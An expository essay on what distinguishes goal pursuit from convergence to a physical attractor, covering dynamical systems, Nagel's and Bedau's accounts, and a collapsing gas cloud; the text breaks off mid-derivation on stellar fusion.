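# Physical attractors and goal pursuit: what separates them

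## The question and the concepts it needs

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing an outcome rather than merely ending up in it. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), gives a woodpecker hunting for grubs as an example of a system with this property, and a pendulum returning to rest as an example of one without it. Hardly anyone disputes these classifications, but it is much less clear what justifies them, since both systems can reach the same sort of end from many starting points and get back on course after being disturbed. Philosophers and biologists have argued about the difference since at least the 1940s, when engineers were building machines that steered themselves toward targets. The argument now also matters to people who study trained AI models and want to know whether a model pursues an outcome or only tends to produce it.

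In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Filings near a magnet fly to its surface and stick. If a card covers the poles, the filings press against it forever, though a short trip around its edge would bring them to the magnet. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if somebody builds a wall, he climbs it or finds another way around. James concluded that the filings' path is fixed and "whether it reaches the end depends on accidents," whereas the lover's end is fixed and his path can vary without limit.

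James's other pair, air bubbles and a frog, shows what going around an obstacle involves. Bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar, although a slight descent to the rim would free them. A frog in the same place swims up, meets the glass, explores, and finally swims down, away from the air, and out under the rim. This suggests a *detour test*, in which we put a barrier between a system and the outcome it has been approaching and see whether the system moves away from the outcome in order to reach it. The retreat has to depend on the barrier and lead around it, because a swinging pendulum also moves away from its resting point twice in every cycle, whether or not there is a barrier.

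An experimenter can also interfere with the animal instead of its surroundings. James describes a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres would often still escape from under a glass bell. James declined to say whether the physiologists had drawn the right conclusions from such cases, but he adopted their underlying principle that pursuing future ends by choosing means is the mark of mind. Many later writers on goal-directedness keep the contrast without tying it to mind. They also have reason to treat a failed test as weaker evidence than a passed one, because a frog under a wide enough jar would drown even though it was still seeking air.

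### State space, attractors and dissipation

The mathematics of dynamical systems has exact terms for what the filings and the frog have in common. A system's *state* is everything one must know about it now to work out what it does next. Its *state space* is the set of all its possible states, each represented by a point. As the system changes, its state moves through this space along a path called a *trajectory*. *Go with the flow*, a chapter by Mainieri, Cvitanović and Spiegel in an online textbook on chaos, adds an evolution rule, which gives the state that follows any starting state after a given length of time.

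Take a bead that a spring pulls toward a point through thick syrup. Let x be the bead's distance from that point, positive on one side and negative on the other. The syrup is so thick that the bead's speed depends only on how hard the spring pulls, so x alone fixes the state. The equation of motion is

dx/dt = −kx,

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes and k is a positive constant. When x is positive it shrinks, when x is negative it climbs toward zero, and at x = 0 the bead stays put. A bead that starts at x₀ is at x₀e^(−kt) after time t. With k equal to 1 per second, a bead that starts 10 centimetres out is 3.7 centimetres out after one second and less than a millimetre out after five.

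The point x = 0 is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting states that lead to it, is the whole line. Mainieri and colleagues also count cycles that repeat indefinitely and irregular motions that never repeat as attractors, and they note that one state space may hold several attractors, each with its own basin. For example, a ball rolling with friction over a landscape with two valleys has an attractor at the bottom of each.

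Mathematicians have not settled on one definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several and proposed a broader one that drops the requirement that a system return after small disturbances. On his definition, a set is an attractor if a randomly chosen starting point has some chance of ending up in it, and if no smaller closed set would attract essentially the same points. One of his examples is a rule that moves points around a circle, always in the same direction, with shorter and shorter steps as they near a certain spot. Every point ends up at that spot, but a point nudged slightly past it travels the whole circle before coming back. The point moves away from the outcome before reaching it, even though there is no barrier and one would not call its path a detour.

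There is a way to see that the bead must converge without solving its equation. Let V = x²/2, which is proportional to the energy in the stretched spring. Along any trajectory,

dV/dt = x · dx/dt = −kx².

A square is never negative, so V can only fall, and it stops falling only at x = 0. Such a quantity is called a Lyapunov function.

V also explains why the filings get stuck. If the bead moves in a plane, with the same equation for its second coordinate y, it heads straight for the centre, and V is half its squared distance from there. A smooth wall now runs along the line x = 1 from y = −1 to y = 1. A bead that starts at (3, 6) crosses that line at y = 2, misses the wall and reaches the centre. A bead that starts at (3, 0) hits the wall at (1, 0) and stays there. One that starts at (3, 1.5) hits the wall at (1, 0.5), slides along it to (1, 0) and stays there too. To get free, the bead would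 have to move from (1, 0), where V is one half, to an end of the wall, at (1, 1) or (1, −1), where V is 1, but V can only fall. So whether the bead reaches the centre depends on where it happened to start, which illustrates James's remark about accidents.

Romeo's distance from Juliet increases while he walks along the wall. Some other quantity may decrease, such as the length of the shortest open route to her, but that quantity depends on where the wall is, whereas the bead's V is the same with or without a wall.

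The bead comes to rest because the syrup takes energy from it. *Dissipation* is this loss of energy from the tracked motion, usually as heat. Without the syrup, the bead swings back and forth for ever. Its position alone no longer determines what happens next, because it can pass the same point at different speeds and in either direction, so the state space now needs velocity as well as position. That space has no attractor. Shocklab's course notes, *Conservative systems*, give a short proof for resting points. Energy stays constant along a frictionless trajectory, so a resting state could attract all the states around it only if they all had the same energy as the resting state. They don't, because a bead that is farther out or moving faster has more energy.

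A more general argument rules out attractors of other shapes. Without friction, a patch of neighbouring starting states may stretch and bend as the states evolve, but it keeps its area, or its volume where the state space has more dimensions. This is Liouville's theorem. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, shows that for a pendulum the area stays constant without damping and shrinks at a rate equal to the damping coefficient with it. *Liouville's Theorem*, a section of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Classical Mechanics*, explains the consequence for attractors. If the states available to a frictionless system fill only a finite volume, the patch's images at regular intervals must eventually overlap, because they all have the same volume and would otherwise run out of room. Tracing two overlapping images backwards until the earlier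 one is the original patch shows that some states return to the patch they started from. In fact, almost every trajectory eventually comes back as close as one likes to its beginning, so no patch can move permanently into an attractor somewhere else. For a gas that starts in one corner of a perfectly sealed room, the theorem implies that the atoms will gather in that corner again after an immensely long wait.

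The restriction to positions and velocities matters because in other coordinates the volume can stay constant even though the system comes to rest. The same textbook section gives the example of a damped spring described with a specially constructed momentum that grows exponentially while the position shrinks. The states then no longer fit in a finite volume, so the argument about running out of room does not apply.

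The section treats friction as energy passing to parts of the world that the model omits, so friction depends on what the description leaves out. If the system includes every molecule of the syrup and is sealed in a box, classical mechanics gives a frictionless system with no attractor. The bead's attractor appears in a description that tracks the bead and ignores the molecules. Once someone has chosen those variables, the bead's convergence is a fact, but the choice comes before any discussion of goals.

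Dissipation also makes it harder to tell where a system started. Two beads that start 10 centimetres apart are 3.7 centimetres apart after a second, and soon no one could tell by ordinary measurement which was which. *Introduction to Strange Attractors*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes this as a loss of information about initial conditions. Because of this loss, one can predict where a convergent system will end up while knowing very little about where it began, which is partly why people tend to explain such a system by its end state.

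### Persistence and plasticity

Two behavioural signs of goal-directedness recur in the literature. *Persistence* is returning to the path toward an outcome after being knocked off it. *Plasticity* is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Bedau takes his versions from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who added that persistence holds only within limits, since enough interference will stop any system. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo. If the noise of passing whales draws the torpedo off course, it shows persistence by turning back toward its target ship once they have gone. It shows plasticity by finding the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west.

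The bead shows both persistence and plasticity. It shows persistence because it returns to the centre after a disturbance. If somebody pushes it from 2 centimetres to 7 centimetres from the centre, the same equation still applies, and five seconds later the bead is half a millimetre from the centre. In general, a push of size d adds d·e^(−kt) to the bead's position at time t after the push, and this term decays at the same rate as the rest of its displacement. The bead shows plasticity because x₀e^(−kt) tends to zero for any starting position x₀, on either side of the centre.

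The bead clearly shows both signs. Lee and McShea turned the signs into measurements, which they tried out on swimming bacteria and on a person following a heat gradient. They measure persistence by how much likelier than chance a thing is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by comparing the length of its route with that of a perfectly directed traveller from the same starting distance. They don't simply measure whether the thing reaches the goal, because in one or two dimensions without boundaries, even a random walk eventually does. On the line, the bead moves toward the centre from every point and always takes the shortest route, so it would get the best possible score on both measures. A bacterium would score lower because it often strays from the direct route.

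Lee and McShea say that their measures cannot be used to settle whether a system is goal-directed, and they designed them for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. The bead shows why this caution is needed. Bedau calls the general difficulty the *equilibrium problem*, and the usual example is a marble in a bowl.

### What the further difference could be

If we accept this result and call the bead goal-directed, then, as Nagel saw, the term will cover nearly every process in nature and no longer distinguish anything. Some researchers still accept much of this result. *Defining optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, treats attractors as a boring kind of optimizer and agents as the interesting kind. The boundary of the interesting class still has to be drawn, and the page acknowledges that there is no accepted formal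 definition.

The question is whether some further fact, beyond convergence, persistence and plasticity, makes certain systems goal-directed. Any such fact might concern a system's parts, its history, what is good for it, or what it would do in other circumstances. Alternatively, the difference could be one of degree, with beads and bacteria at different places on one or more scales. Lee and McShea lean towards this view, and McShea and Babcock argue against the sharp dichotomies that others have used to distinguish systems with purposes. Or the difference could depend on the describer, who finds it useful to speak of goals in some cases and pointless in others.

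The main answers fall roughly into these families. Cybernetic theorists look for negative feedback, in which a deviation from some value causes a change that reduces the deviation. Nagel's *system-property view* is related but broader, and holds that goal-directedness depends on how a system is organised and behaves now, whatever its history. Among biological accounts, Ernst Mayr's requires an evolved program that guides the process. Others appeal to past selection or to the way an organism maintains itself, and Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* takes the second approach. Bedau defends a value-based account, which holds that goal pursuit cannot be separated from physical attractors without referring to what is good. Dispositional accounts consider what a system would do if its state, its surroundings or its own workings were different. One example is Alex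 Flint's definition of an *optimizing system* as one that moves from a broad set of states to a small target set despite disturbances. Interpretive accounts follow Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has goals when treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a good way to predict it.

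## A marble in a bowl and a damped pendulum

If someone lets go of a marble on the side of a bowl, it rolls down, overshoots the bottom, climbs part of the way up the other side and, after doing this a number of times, stops at the lowest point. A pendulum hanging in air behaves in much the same way. For small swings, the angle θ between the pendulum and the vertical obeys

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L)θ − γ(dθ/dt),

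where g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the pendulum's length and γ measures the drag of the air. The first term pulls the bob toward the vertical and the second slows it down. When the drag is light, the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−γt/2). With γ equal to 0.2 per second, a pendulum that starts at 10 degrees swings less than 4 degrees to either side after ten seconds, and about a fortieth of a degree after a minute.

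Both systems show plasticity, since the marble reaches the bottom from any side of the bowl and the pendulum comes to rest from either side and over a wide range of starting speeds. They also show persistence. If a gust of wind sets the pendulum swinging again, the same equation governs the new swings, and they die away as the old ones did. Unlike the bead in syrup, the marble and the bob repeatedly overshoot their resting points. This does not disqualify them, because, as Bedau notes, theorists who define goal-directedness by behaviour require only that a system approach its goal or oscillate around it.

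A hard enough push will send the marble over the rim. If the bowl is 5 centimetres deep and friction is negligible, a rolling marble escapes when it crosses the bottom faster than about 0.84 metres per second, and otherwise stays in the basin of attraction. As Nagel recognised, persistence always has limits, so this limit does not disqualify the marble.

Bedau also gives the example of a frictionless pendulum, with endless swinging as its equilibrium. This example is less convincing because the pendulum never returns to its earlier motion after a push changes the size of its swing, since nothing removes the added energy. The marble and the damped pendulum don't have this weakness, and they are enough to raise the equilibrium problem. Solving it would take a condition that excludes them but includes systems that do pursue goals.

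Nagel worries that if marbles and pendulums count as goal-directed, the term will cover nearly everything. Bedau also objects to counting them, using the case of a faulty system. Suppose that a healthy body keeps its blood at about 90 per cent water and that a disease causes it to settle at 85 per cent instead. The diseased body returns to 85 per cent after disturbances, so judged by its behaviour, 85 per cent is its goal and nothing has gone wrong. This objection counts against any account that infers a system's goal from its behaviour alone.

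Bedau also rejects the reply that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Woodpeckers' goals would then depend on the existence of humans, and undiscovered organisms would have none. A marble would also become goal-directed if somebody cared whether it returned to the bottom of its bowl.

### Water in the blood

Nagel wanted to keep the behavioural signs and add something to them. He set out his account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised it in lectures at Columbia University in 1977. In the lectures he rejected two rival views, which Okasha (2022) describes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. The first is that goal-directed behaviour comes from an intention or something like it, which Nagel thought could not cover a tadpole's development into a frog. The second is that it comes from an internal program. Nagel objected that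 the knee-jerk reflex has a program but no goal, and that people recognise goal-directed processes without seeing the programs that control them. Okasha finds the second objection weak, because how people recognise a thing may differ from what makes it that thing.

Nagel opposed both and defended the system-property view. Tugby (2024) points out in *The property of goal-directedness* that, on this view, even a system that came together by accident could be goal-directed.

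Nagel's main example was the regulation of water in the blood. In his simplified version, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When a person drinks, the kidneys work faster and the muscles release less. When a person sweats, the opposite happens. The blood therefore stays close to 90 per cent water.

Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), sets out the formal version of Nagel's account. It concerns a system S and a state G, such as having blood that is about 90 per cent water. Variables describe the condition of each part of S that affects whether S is in G. A *primary variation* is a change in one of these variables that would take S out of G if the others stayed the same. S is "directively organised" toward G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other variables change in a way that keeps S in G or brings it back. Environmental changes can be added as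 a further variable. Nagel allowed for degrees of directive organisation, since one system may compensate for a wider range of variations than another.

A little algebra shows how much the blood has in common with a bead on a spring. Let w be the percentage of water in the blood, and let x = w − 90 be its distance from the usual value. Suppose that the kidneys lower w at a rate r + ax and the muscles raise it at a rate r − bx, where r, a and b are positive constants. Then

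dx/dt = (r − bx) − (r + ax) = −(a + b)x.

This is the equation of the bead in syrup, with a + b in place of k. If the person also drinks steadily, which adds a constant d to the right-hand side, x settles at d/(a + b) instead of zero, just as a steady push would hold the bead slightly off centre. One could not tell from a record of x over time whether it came from a spring or from kidneys. Any difference between the two cases must lie in what produces the restoring change.

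Nagel looked for the difference in the relations between the variables. To plasticity and persistence he added a requirement that Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who had been his student, states in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980): the variables that control the process must be independent over their normal range. Two variables are independent in this sense if, within limits, either can have any value at a given moment whatever the value of the other. The marble seems to fail this requirement. In a shallow bowl whose height at distance x from the centre is h(x), the force that pushes a marble of mass m back toward the bottom is roughly

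F = −mg·h′(x),

where h′(x) is the slope of the bowl at that point. Once someone has fixed the bowl and the distance, only one force is possible.

Nagel had earlier been less confident that any such condition would work. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book that leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. As evidence, Nagel noted that scholars before Newton had counted falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that later physicists reclassified them.

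### Six attempts to exclude the pendulum

Nagel did not make clear which variables must be independent, and Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure". Bedau considered six conditions, S1 to S6, that might state the requirement properly or improve on it, and argued that none of them solves the equilibrium problem.

**S1** requires that at least two independent variables govern the system. Bedau grants that this excludes a marble in a bowl and a simple pendulum, but he describes two slightly more complicated pendulums that meet the requirement. The rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature of the air. The balloon pendulum hangs from a drifting balloon, so the pull of gravity on its bob varies with altitude. Temperature and air pressure don't follow from gravity, so each pendulum has two independent variables. Both counterexamples succeed. Changes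 in length or gravity alter how fast a pendulum swings, but for any positive values of the two, the bob ends up hanging straight down. Bedau could have used an ordinary pendulum, because real pendulums vary in length and drag for many reasons. Even an ideal pendulum arguably satisfies S1, since its bob can pass a given point at different speeds, which makes position and speed independent.

A defender of Nagel can reply that temperature and altitude do nothing to bring the bob back. **S2** therefore requires two independent *restoring* forces, as the kidneys and the muscles seem to provide. Bedau answers with a magnetic pendulum, which has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to the bottom. This pendulum satisfies S2 if "independent" means only that the forces have separate physical sources. It fails on Nagel's stricter definition, because the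 angle of the bob determines both forces and neither can vary while the other stays fixed. But the kidneys and the muscles fail on that definition too, since the concentration of water in the blood determines how fast each of them works. S2 doesn't distinguish the blood from the pendulum on either definition, so Bedau's conclusion survives, although his example needs more care than he gave it.

**S3** requires at least two restoring variables that are independent but coordinated. This excludes the rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums. In the magnetic pendulum, for example, gravity and magnetism pull the bob in the same direction without responding to each other. Bedau objects that S3 also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds directly only to the water in the blood and not to the other, just as gravity and the magnet each act only on the bob. If responding to a shared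 quantity counted as coordination, the magnetic pendulum would no longer be excluded. The objection works for the blood as Nagel described it. It is less secure for real mammals, because the brain monitors the concentration of the blood and sends a hormone to the kidneys, so there may be more coordination than in Nagel's example. Bedau also holds that certain complicated equilibrium systems satisfy S3 without having goals, but he argues for this in another paper.

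**S4** instead requires the deflecting variables, which push the system off course, to be independent of the restoring variables, which bring it back. Bedau thinks that all the pendulums fail this test because their deflecting and restoring forces balance. That can't be true of a bob on its way back, since balanced forces would not accelerate it. But the bob's displacement does determine the force that returns it, which is enough to violate S4. The same is true of the blood. An excess of water determines how hard the kidneys work, and if it didn't, the blood would not be regulated at all. So S4 excludes the systems that Nagel wanted to include. S4 could count outside disturbances, such as the gust of wind, as the deflecting variables, but then the pendulum and the blood would both pass. Wind of any strength can strike the bob at any angle, and a person can drink at any rate whatever the kidneys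 are doing.

Nagel saw this difficulty after the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised his earlier position, and **S5** is his repair. It requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the governor of a steam engine. When the governor is detached, no law of nature links the spread of its arms to the speed of the engine, so the link exists only because somebody has connected the parts. Nagel thought that a pendulum is different because laws of nature alone link its restoring force to its displacement.

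Bedau replies that if the bowl is shattered, a marble among the fragments no longer rolls back when someone moves it. The link between its displacement and the restoring force therefore also depended on how the parts fitted together. The formula for the marble supports him, because the restoring force depends on the bowl's slope h′(x) as well as the gravitational factor mg. On a flat floor the slope is zero, so nothing restores the marble. Cutting a pendulum's string has a similar effect. Bedau's counterexample succeeds, and it also undermines Tugby's explanation of why the marble is excluded, which is that the laws of motion fix both the displacing and the restoring forces. The laws fix these forces only for a given bowl, just as they fix the behaviour of a steam engine only for a given arrangement of its parts.

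**S6**, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring variables not be simple and direct. This excludes the marble but not the woodpecker. To show that complexity is not enough, Bedau describes an absurdly complicated pendulum that nobody would say has a goal. Its steel bob hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the whole device hangs from the bob of a second pendulum in a gravity-free chamber. The chamber's temperature, and therefore the band's length, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

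This is the weakest of the six counterexamples. When something displaces the bob, the magnet pulls it back directly. The traffic and the waterfall change the conditions under which this happens, but they don't add steps between deflection and restoration. A light sensor that detected the bob's position and a motor that adjusted the magnet in response would add steps, but many people would then say that the device was controlling the bob and so had a goal. A better counterexample would have many steps without such control. For instance, the moving bob could push fluid through a kilometre of pipe and lift a weight at the far end, which would then push the fluid back. This device seems no more goal-directed than a marble, even though the connection is indirect. S6 is therefore probably false as it stands, but some particular kind of indirect connection might still be enough.

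Six failures do not show that every attempt must fail. Bedau refers to a more general argument that he gives elsewhere, and Okasha agrees that no version of the approach has both excluded the marble and solved the approach's other problems. But Bedau's examples concern behaviour and relations between variables. He says only in a note that his conclusions extend to accounts that require an internal mechanism such as negative feedback, and Tugby thinks that requiring negative feedback does exclude the marble. Tugby also mentions that one could call the marble goal-directed to a small degree.

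### Value as the missing ingredient

Bedau himself argues that marbles and pendulums lack goals when keeping their equilibrium has no value for anything. The woodpecker benefits from hunting grubs and a mammal from keeping its temperature steady, but a pendulum can come to rest without benefiting anything.

To test this idea, Bedau keeps the marble and bowl the same but imagines two cases in which their behaviour benefits an animal or people. In the first, an animal has an organ like a marble in a bowl, and the animal keeps its balance as long as the marble-like part stays at the bottom of the bowl-like part. In the second, people put a marble in a bowl on a flat surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. Bedau says that in both cases the marble has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system, though it moves just as it did before.

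Bedau argues that the animal and the people do not make the difference by adding complexity, because a marble-like system could also belong to a solar system with many planets, moons and comets, and neither would have a goal. This argument is too quick, because the animal uses the marble to correct its posture, while the solar system does not use it to correct anything. The animal has both a beneficiary and a control mechanism and the solar system has neither, so the comparison cannot show which of the two matters.

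It is also doubtful that the marble acquires a goal in either example. Bedau writes that the organ and the instrument are "at least parts" of goal-directed systems. Okasha, discussing Mayr, observes that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Similarly, the marble in the organ is for balance, but it is the animal that pursues balance. The examples show that the same physical motion can have a function in one setting and none in another.

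Bedau treats value as necessary for having a goal, but not sufficient, and a lake with an outlet shows why. When rain raises the lake, more water flows out and the level falls again. The steady level is good for the fish, but the lake has no more of a goal than an equilibrium system that benefits nothing. To exclude the lake, value must play what Bedau calls an appropriate role.

In another paper he describes possible roles, which Allen, Bekoff and Lauder summarise in *Nature's Purposes* as three grades. In the lowest grade, a thing merely has good effects, perhaps by accident, as the lake does. In the middle grade, a thing is selected for effects that happen to be good. Natural selection favoured fins, for example, because they helped fish to swim. Swimming is good for fish, but that played no part in the selection. In the highest grade, a person or some other mechanism selects a thing *because*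 its effects are good, as when people choose a marble and a bowl to test a surface. The middle grade would separate fins from lakes, but it would do so through the history of fins, and the system-property view had left history out.

### Worthless and harmful goals

Suppose a factory fault produces a wheeled robot that pushes any loose pebble onto one particular paving stone. If someone takes the pebble away, the robot brings it back, and if someone puts up a fence, the robot pushes the pebble away from the stone and around the end of the fence. Nobody wanted it to do this and nobody gains from it. The robot passes the detour test that the marble fails, and most people would say that it is trying to get pebbles onto the stone, but they are wrong if value is a necessary condition for goal pursuit.

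Bedau softens the condition in a note, where he says it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended the behaviour to be valuable, even if it isn't. This covers a useless machine whose inventor had high hopes for it, but not the faulty robot. It also fits badly with a case that Tugby takes from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics. They pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. On Bedau's softened condition, the weapon has the goal of hitting enemy targets because its designer intended that, even while it speeds up and changes course to follow somebody else. Tugby also raises a more general problem. An intention is already directed at a goal, so an account that derives machines' goals from human intentions must still explain what it is for a human to have a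 goal.

Bedau could accept that the robot only behaves as if it had a goal, which would fit his claim that a system's causal workings never settle whether it has one. But then two robots with identical circuits could differ in whether they pursue anything, just because one of them clears pebbles from a runway. To predict or stop either robot, someone would need to know the same things about both. The value condition may explain why one robot is worth keeping, but it doesn't seem to distinguish pursuing an outcome from ending up in it.

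Animals that pursue something harmful raise a different problem for the account. Suppose the grubs in a certain tree contain a lethal pesticide. A woodpecker that hunts there will die if it succeeds, yet it hunts in the same way as any other woodpecker. Bedau reasonably answers that hunting grubs is the *kind* of behaviour that benefits woodpeckers, even if this instance does not. But this answer makes the bird's goal depend on what happens to other woodpeckers, or happened to its ancestors.

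Even then, value may not indicate what the goal is. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton rise and sink each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Experimenters can show that light is the goal by moving artificial lamps. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. In a tank with lamps and no predators, the plankton would presumably still follow the light and gain nothing. Value helps explain why plankton behave like this, but an experimenter who knew only what was good for them might well name the wrong goal.

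### Bedau's replies to three objections

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott held that observers project value onto nature through their feelings, and that nothing would be good or bad without consciousness. If he is right, an account that bases goals on value seems to make goals projections too. Bedau accepts that this follows. He claims only that value and goal-directedness go together, so anyone who thinks value is projected should think the same of goals, and anyone who thinks woodpeckers literally have goals should accept that they have real interests. This reply is consistent, but it makes whether a woodpecker really differs from a pendulum depend on an unsettled dispute about value.

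A related objection is that science describes facts, and values are not facts. Bedau answers that the most serious worries concern ethical values such as justice, while his account needs only the idea that something can be good *for* a thing. Water makes a plant healthier, and people can learn this by studying plants. He adds that many philosophers no longer see a clear line between fact and value. The point about plants is stronger, because it relies on ordinary biology rather than on opinion in ethics. Allen and colleagues doubt that Bedau's view will appeal much to working biologists, and they consider it unresolved whether values are natural properties.

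The third objection is that Bedau's account is circular, because it explains ends by what is good, while philosophers since Aristotle have explained a thing's good by its natural function or end. Bedau replies that one can hold a different theory of value, and that the details of this one might prevent a circle. If there is a circle, he thinks goodness and ends could still explain each other informatively, as the concepts of a good theory often do.

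How serious this is depends on what makes something capable of being better or worse off. Bedau contrasts a plant with the vortex in a draining bathtub. Both need a continual supply of water to persist, but he says that water is good only for the plant, because only the plant has interests of its own. He acknowledges that explaining this would take a theory of value, which he does not offer. A common explanation is that a plant has interests because it is a goal-directed system. Anyone who accepts it must be able to tell goal-directed systems from others before applying the value condition to an unfamiliar case.

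## A gas cloud collapsing into a star

A cloud of cold gas in space can collapse under its own gravity, whereas a marble needs a bowl to roll in. Clouds of many shapes and sizes become stars, and a finished star keeps its fuel consumption nearly steady. The cloud is a harder case than the marble because it has far more parts and becomes something that regulates itself, yet hardly anyone would say it is trying to become a star.

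### Gravity against pressure

Every part of a cloud attracts every other part, which pulls the gas inward. The molecules also fly about and collide, and the resulting pressure pushes the gas outward. Astronomers decide which will win by comparing two energies. For a uniform ball of gas with mass M, radius R and temperature T, the thermal energy K and the gravitational energy U are

K = (3/2)(M/m)kT and U = −(3/5)GM²/R,

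where m is the average mass of a particle, k is Boltzmann's constant and G is the gravitational constant. U is negative because it would take energy to pull the gas apart.

The virial theorem, which *Notes on Star Formation* (2015) derives from the equations of motion of a fluid, connects the two. If no other forces matter, a cloud in balance has 2K + U = 0, and a cloud at rest begins to contract if −U is greater than 2K. Writing R in terms of the density ρ turns this condition into a minimum mass for collapse, called the Jeans mass after James Jeans, who studied the problem in 1902:

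M_J = (5kT/Gm)^(3/2) · (3/4πρ)^(1/2).

Hotter gas needs more mass to collapse and denser gas needs less. A stable cloud can therefore start collapsing if something compresses it or if it cools, as *Formation of the first stars* (2018) points out.

Suppose the gas is at 10 K, ten degrees above absolute zero, and has 10,000 particles in each cubic centimetre. Most are hydrogen molecules and some are helium atoms, so the average particle weighs as much as 2.37 hydrogen atoms. The formula then gives 5.2 times the mass of the Sun, in a ball about 0.4 light-years in radius. Without any pressure, this gas would fall to the centre in the free-fall time,

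t = √(3π/32Gρ),

which comes to about 330,000 years. *Lecture notes on black hole binary astrophysics* (2018) compares the free-fall time with the time that sound takes to travel through the cloud, since changes in pressure spread at the speed of sound. In gas this cold, sound covers about 0.19 kilometres per second and needs some 670,000 years to get from the centre to the edge. The gas could fall in before the pressure had time to adjust.

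Published Jeans masses differ because astronomers use different versions of the condition. The University of Maryland lecture notes *Failure of Hydrostatic Equilibrium* require only that −U be greater than K, which gives a little under 2 solar masses for the same gas. That is the smallest mass that gravity can hold together. A cloud of 3 solar masses would meet this weaker condition but would expand at first.

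### Why the cloud must lose heat

Compression heats a gas, and heat raises the Jeans mass, so a collapse can stop itself. Suppose that the temperature rises with density as ρ^(γ−1), where γ is a number that depends on how much of the heat stays in the gas. The Jeans mass then varies as

ρ^((3γ−4)/2).

If all the heat stays in, γ is 5/3 for gas this cold, and a hundredfold rise in density makes the Jeans mass ten times larger. A cloud that began just above the threshold soon falls below it and stops contracting. If all the extra heat escapes, the temperature stays the same, γ is 1, and the same compression makes the Jeans mass ten times smaller. The collapse runs away when γ is below the dividing value of 4/3. According to *Control of star formation by supersonic turbulence*, nothing prevents complete collapse in gas that stays at one temperature.

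Real clouds lose heat by emitting radiation, mostly from molecules and dust grains. In giant clouds the main coolant is carbon monoxide, according to a letter in Physics Today's *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*. Because the Jeans mass falls as the gas contracts, smaller clumps inside the cloud begin to collapse separately. The University of Maryland notes use this to explain why a cloud whose initial Jeans mass is 10,000 solar masses produces many ordinary stars instead of a single gigantic one. They add that the earliest clouds cooled poorly because they contained almost nothing heavier than helium, which may have allowed some of the first stars to reach hundreds of solar masses.

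Eventually the centre of a clump becomes so dense that radiation escapes only slowly. The clump then contracts gradually and stays close to balance, with U nearly equal to −2K. Its total energy is

E = K + U = −K.

When the clump radiates, E falls, so K must rise. The clump gets hotter *because* it loses energy. The contraction releases gravitational energy, half of which heats the gas while the other half escapes as radiation. Nave, in *Gravitational Collapse*, gives about 15 million kelvins as the temperature at which hydrogen begins to fuse. The cloud could not settle without losing energy to radiation, just as the bead could not settle without losing energy to the syrup.

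### Obstacles on the way

Like trapped heat, rotation can hold up a collapse. The University of Maryland notes give the example of one solar mass of gas with a radius of 10¹⁸ centimetres that turns once in 200 million years. If the gas shrank to the size of the Sun and kept its angular momentum, it would turn about once a minute, but at that size it would fly apart if it turned faster than about once every three hours. As the gas shrinks, its rotational energy grows faster than its gravitational energy, so a spin that hardly mattered at the beginning can stop the collapse later.

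Turbulence also supports the gas. *Inefficient star formation in high Mach number environments* (2024) includes it by changing the condition for collapse to

−U > 3Mc² + Mσ²,

where c is the speed of sound and σ measures the speed of the turbulent motions. If these motions carry as much energy as the heat does, the minimum mass in the worked example rises from 5.2 to about 15 solar masses. Magnetic fields resist compression as well. Something certainly delays real clouds, because the Maryland notes put the free-fall time in gas that is not forming stars at about a tenth of the clouds' estimated lifetime.

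Stars do form, so at least some of the gas gets past these obstacles. Magnetic fields that run through a cloud carry angular momentum outward. Spinning gas also collects in a disk, where internal stresses push some of it outward while the rest moves in. These stresses act whether or not a star results, though their effect looks a little like a detour. In parts of the disk with too few charged particles for a magnetic field to act on, this process fails and the gas may just keep circling. It may pile up until some other disturbance moves it on, but that depends on how much gas has gathered, not on where it could get through. The magnetic field removes the spin that holds the gas up but also helps to hold the gas up itself, which shows how little of this is organised around making a star.

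### How a star steadies its fusion

Once fusion begins, it can replace the energy that the star loses as light. Let F be the power that fusion supplies and L the power that leaves as light. The total energy E changes at the rate F − L, and since E = −K, the thermal energy changes at the rate

dK/dt = L − F.

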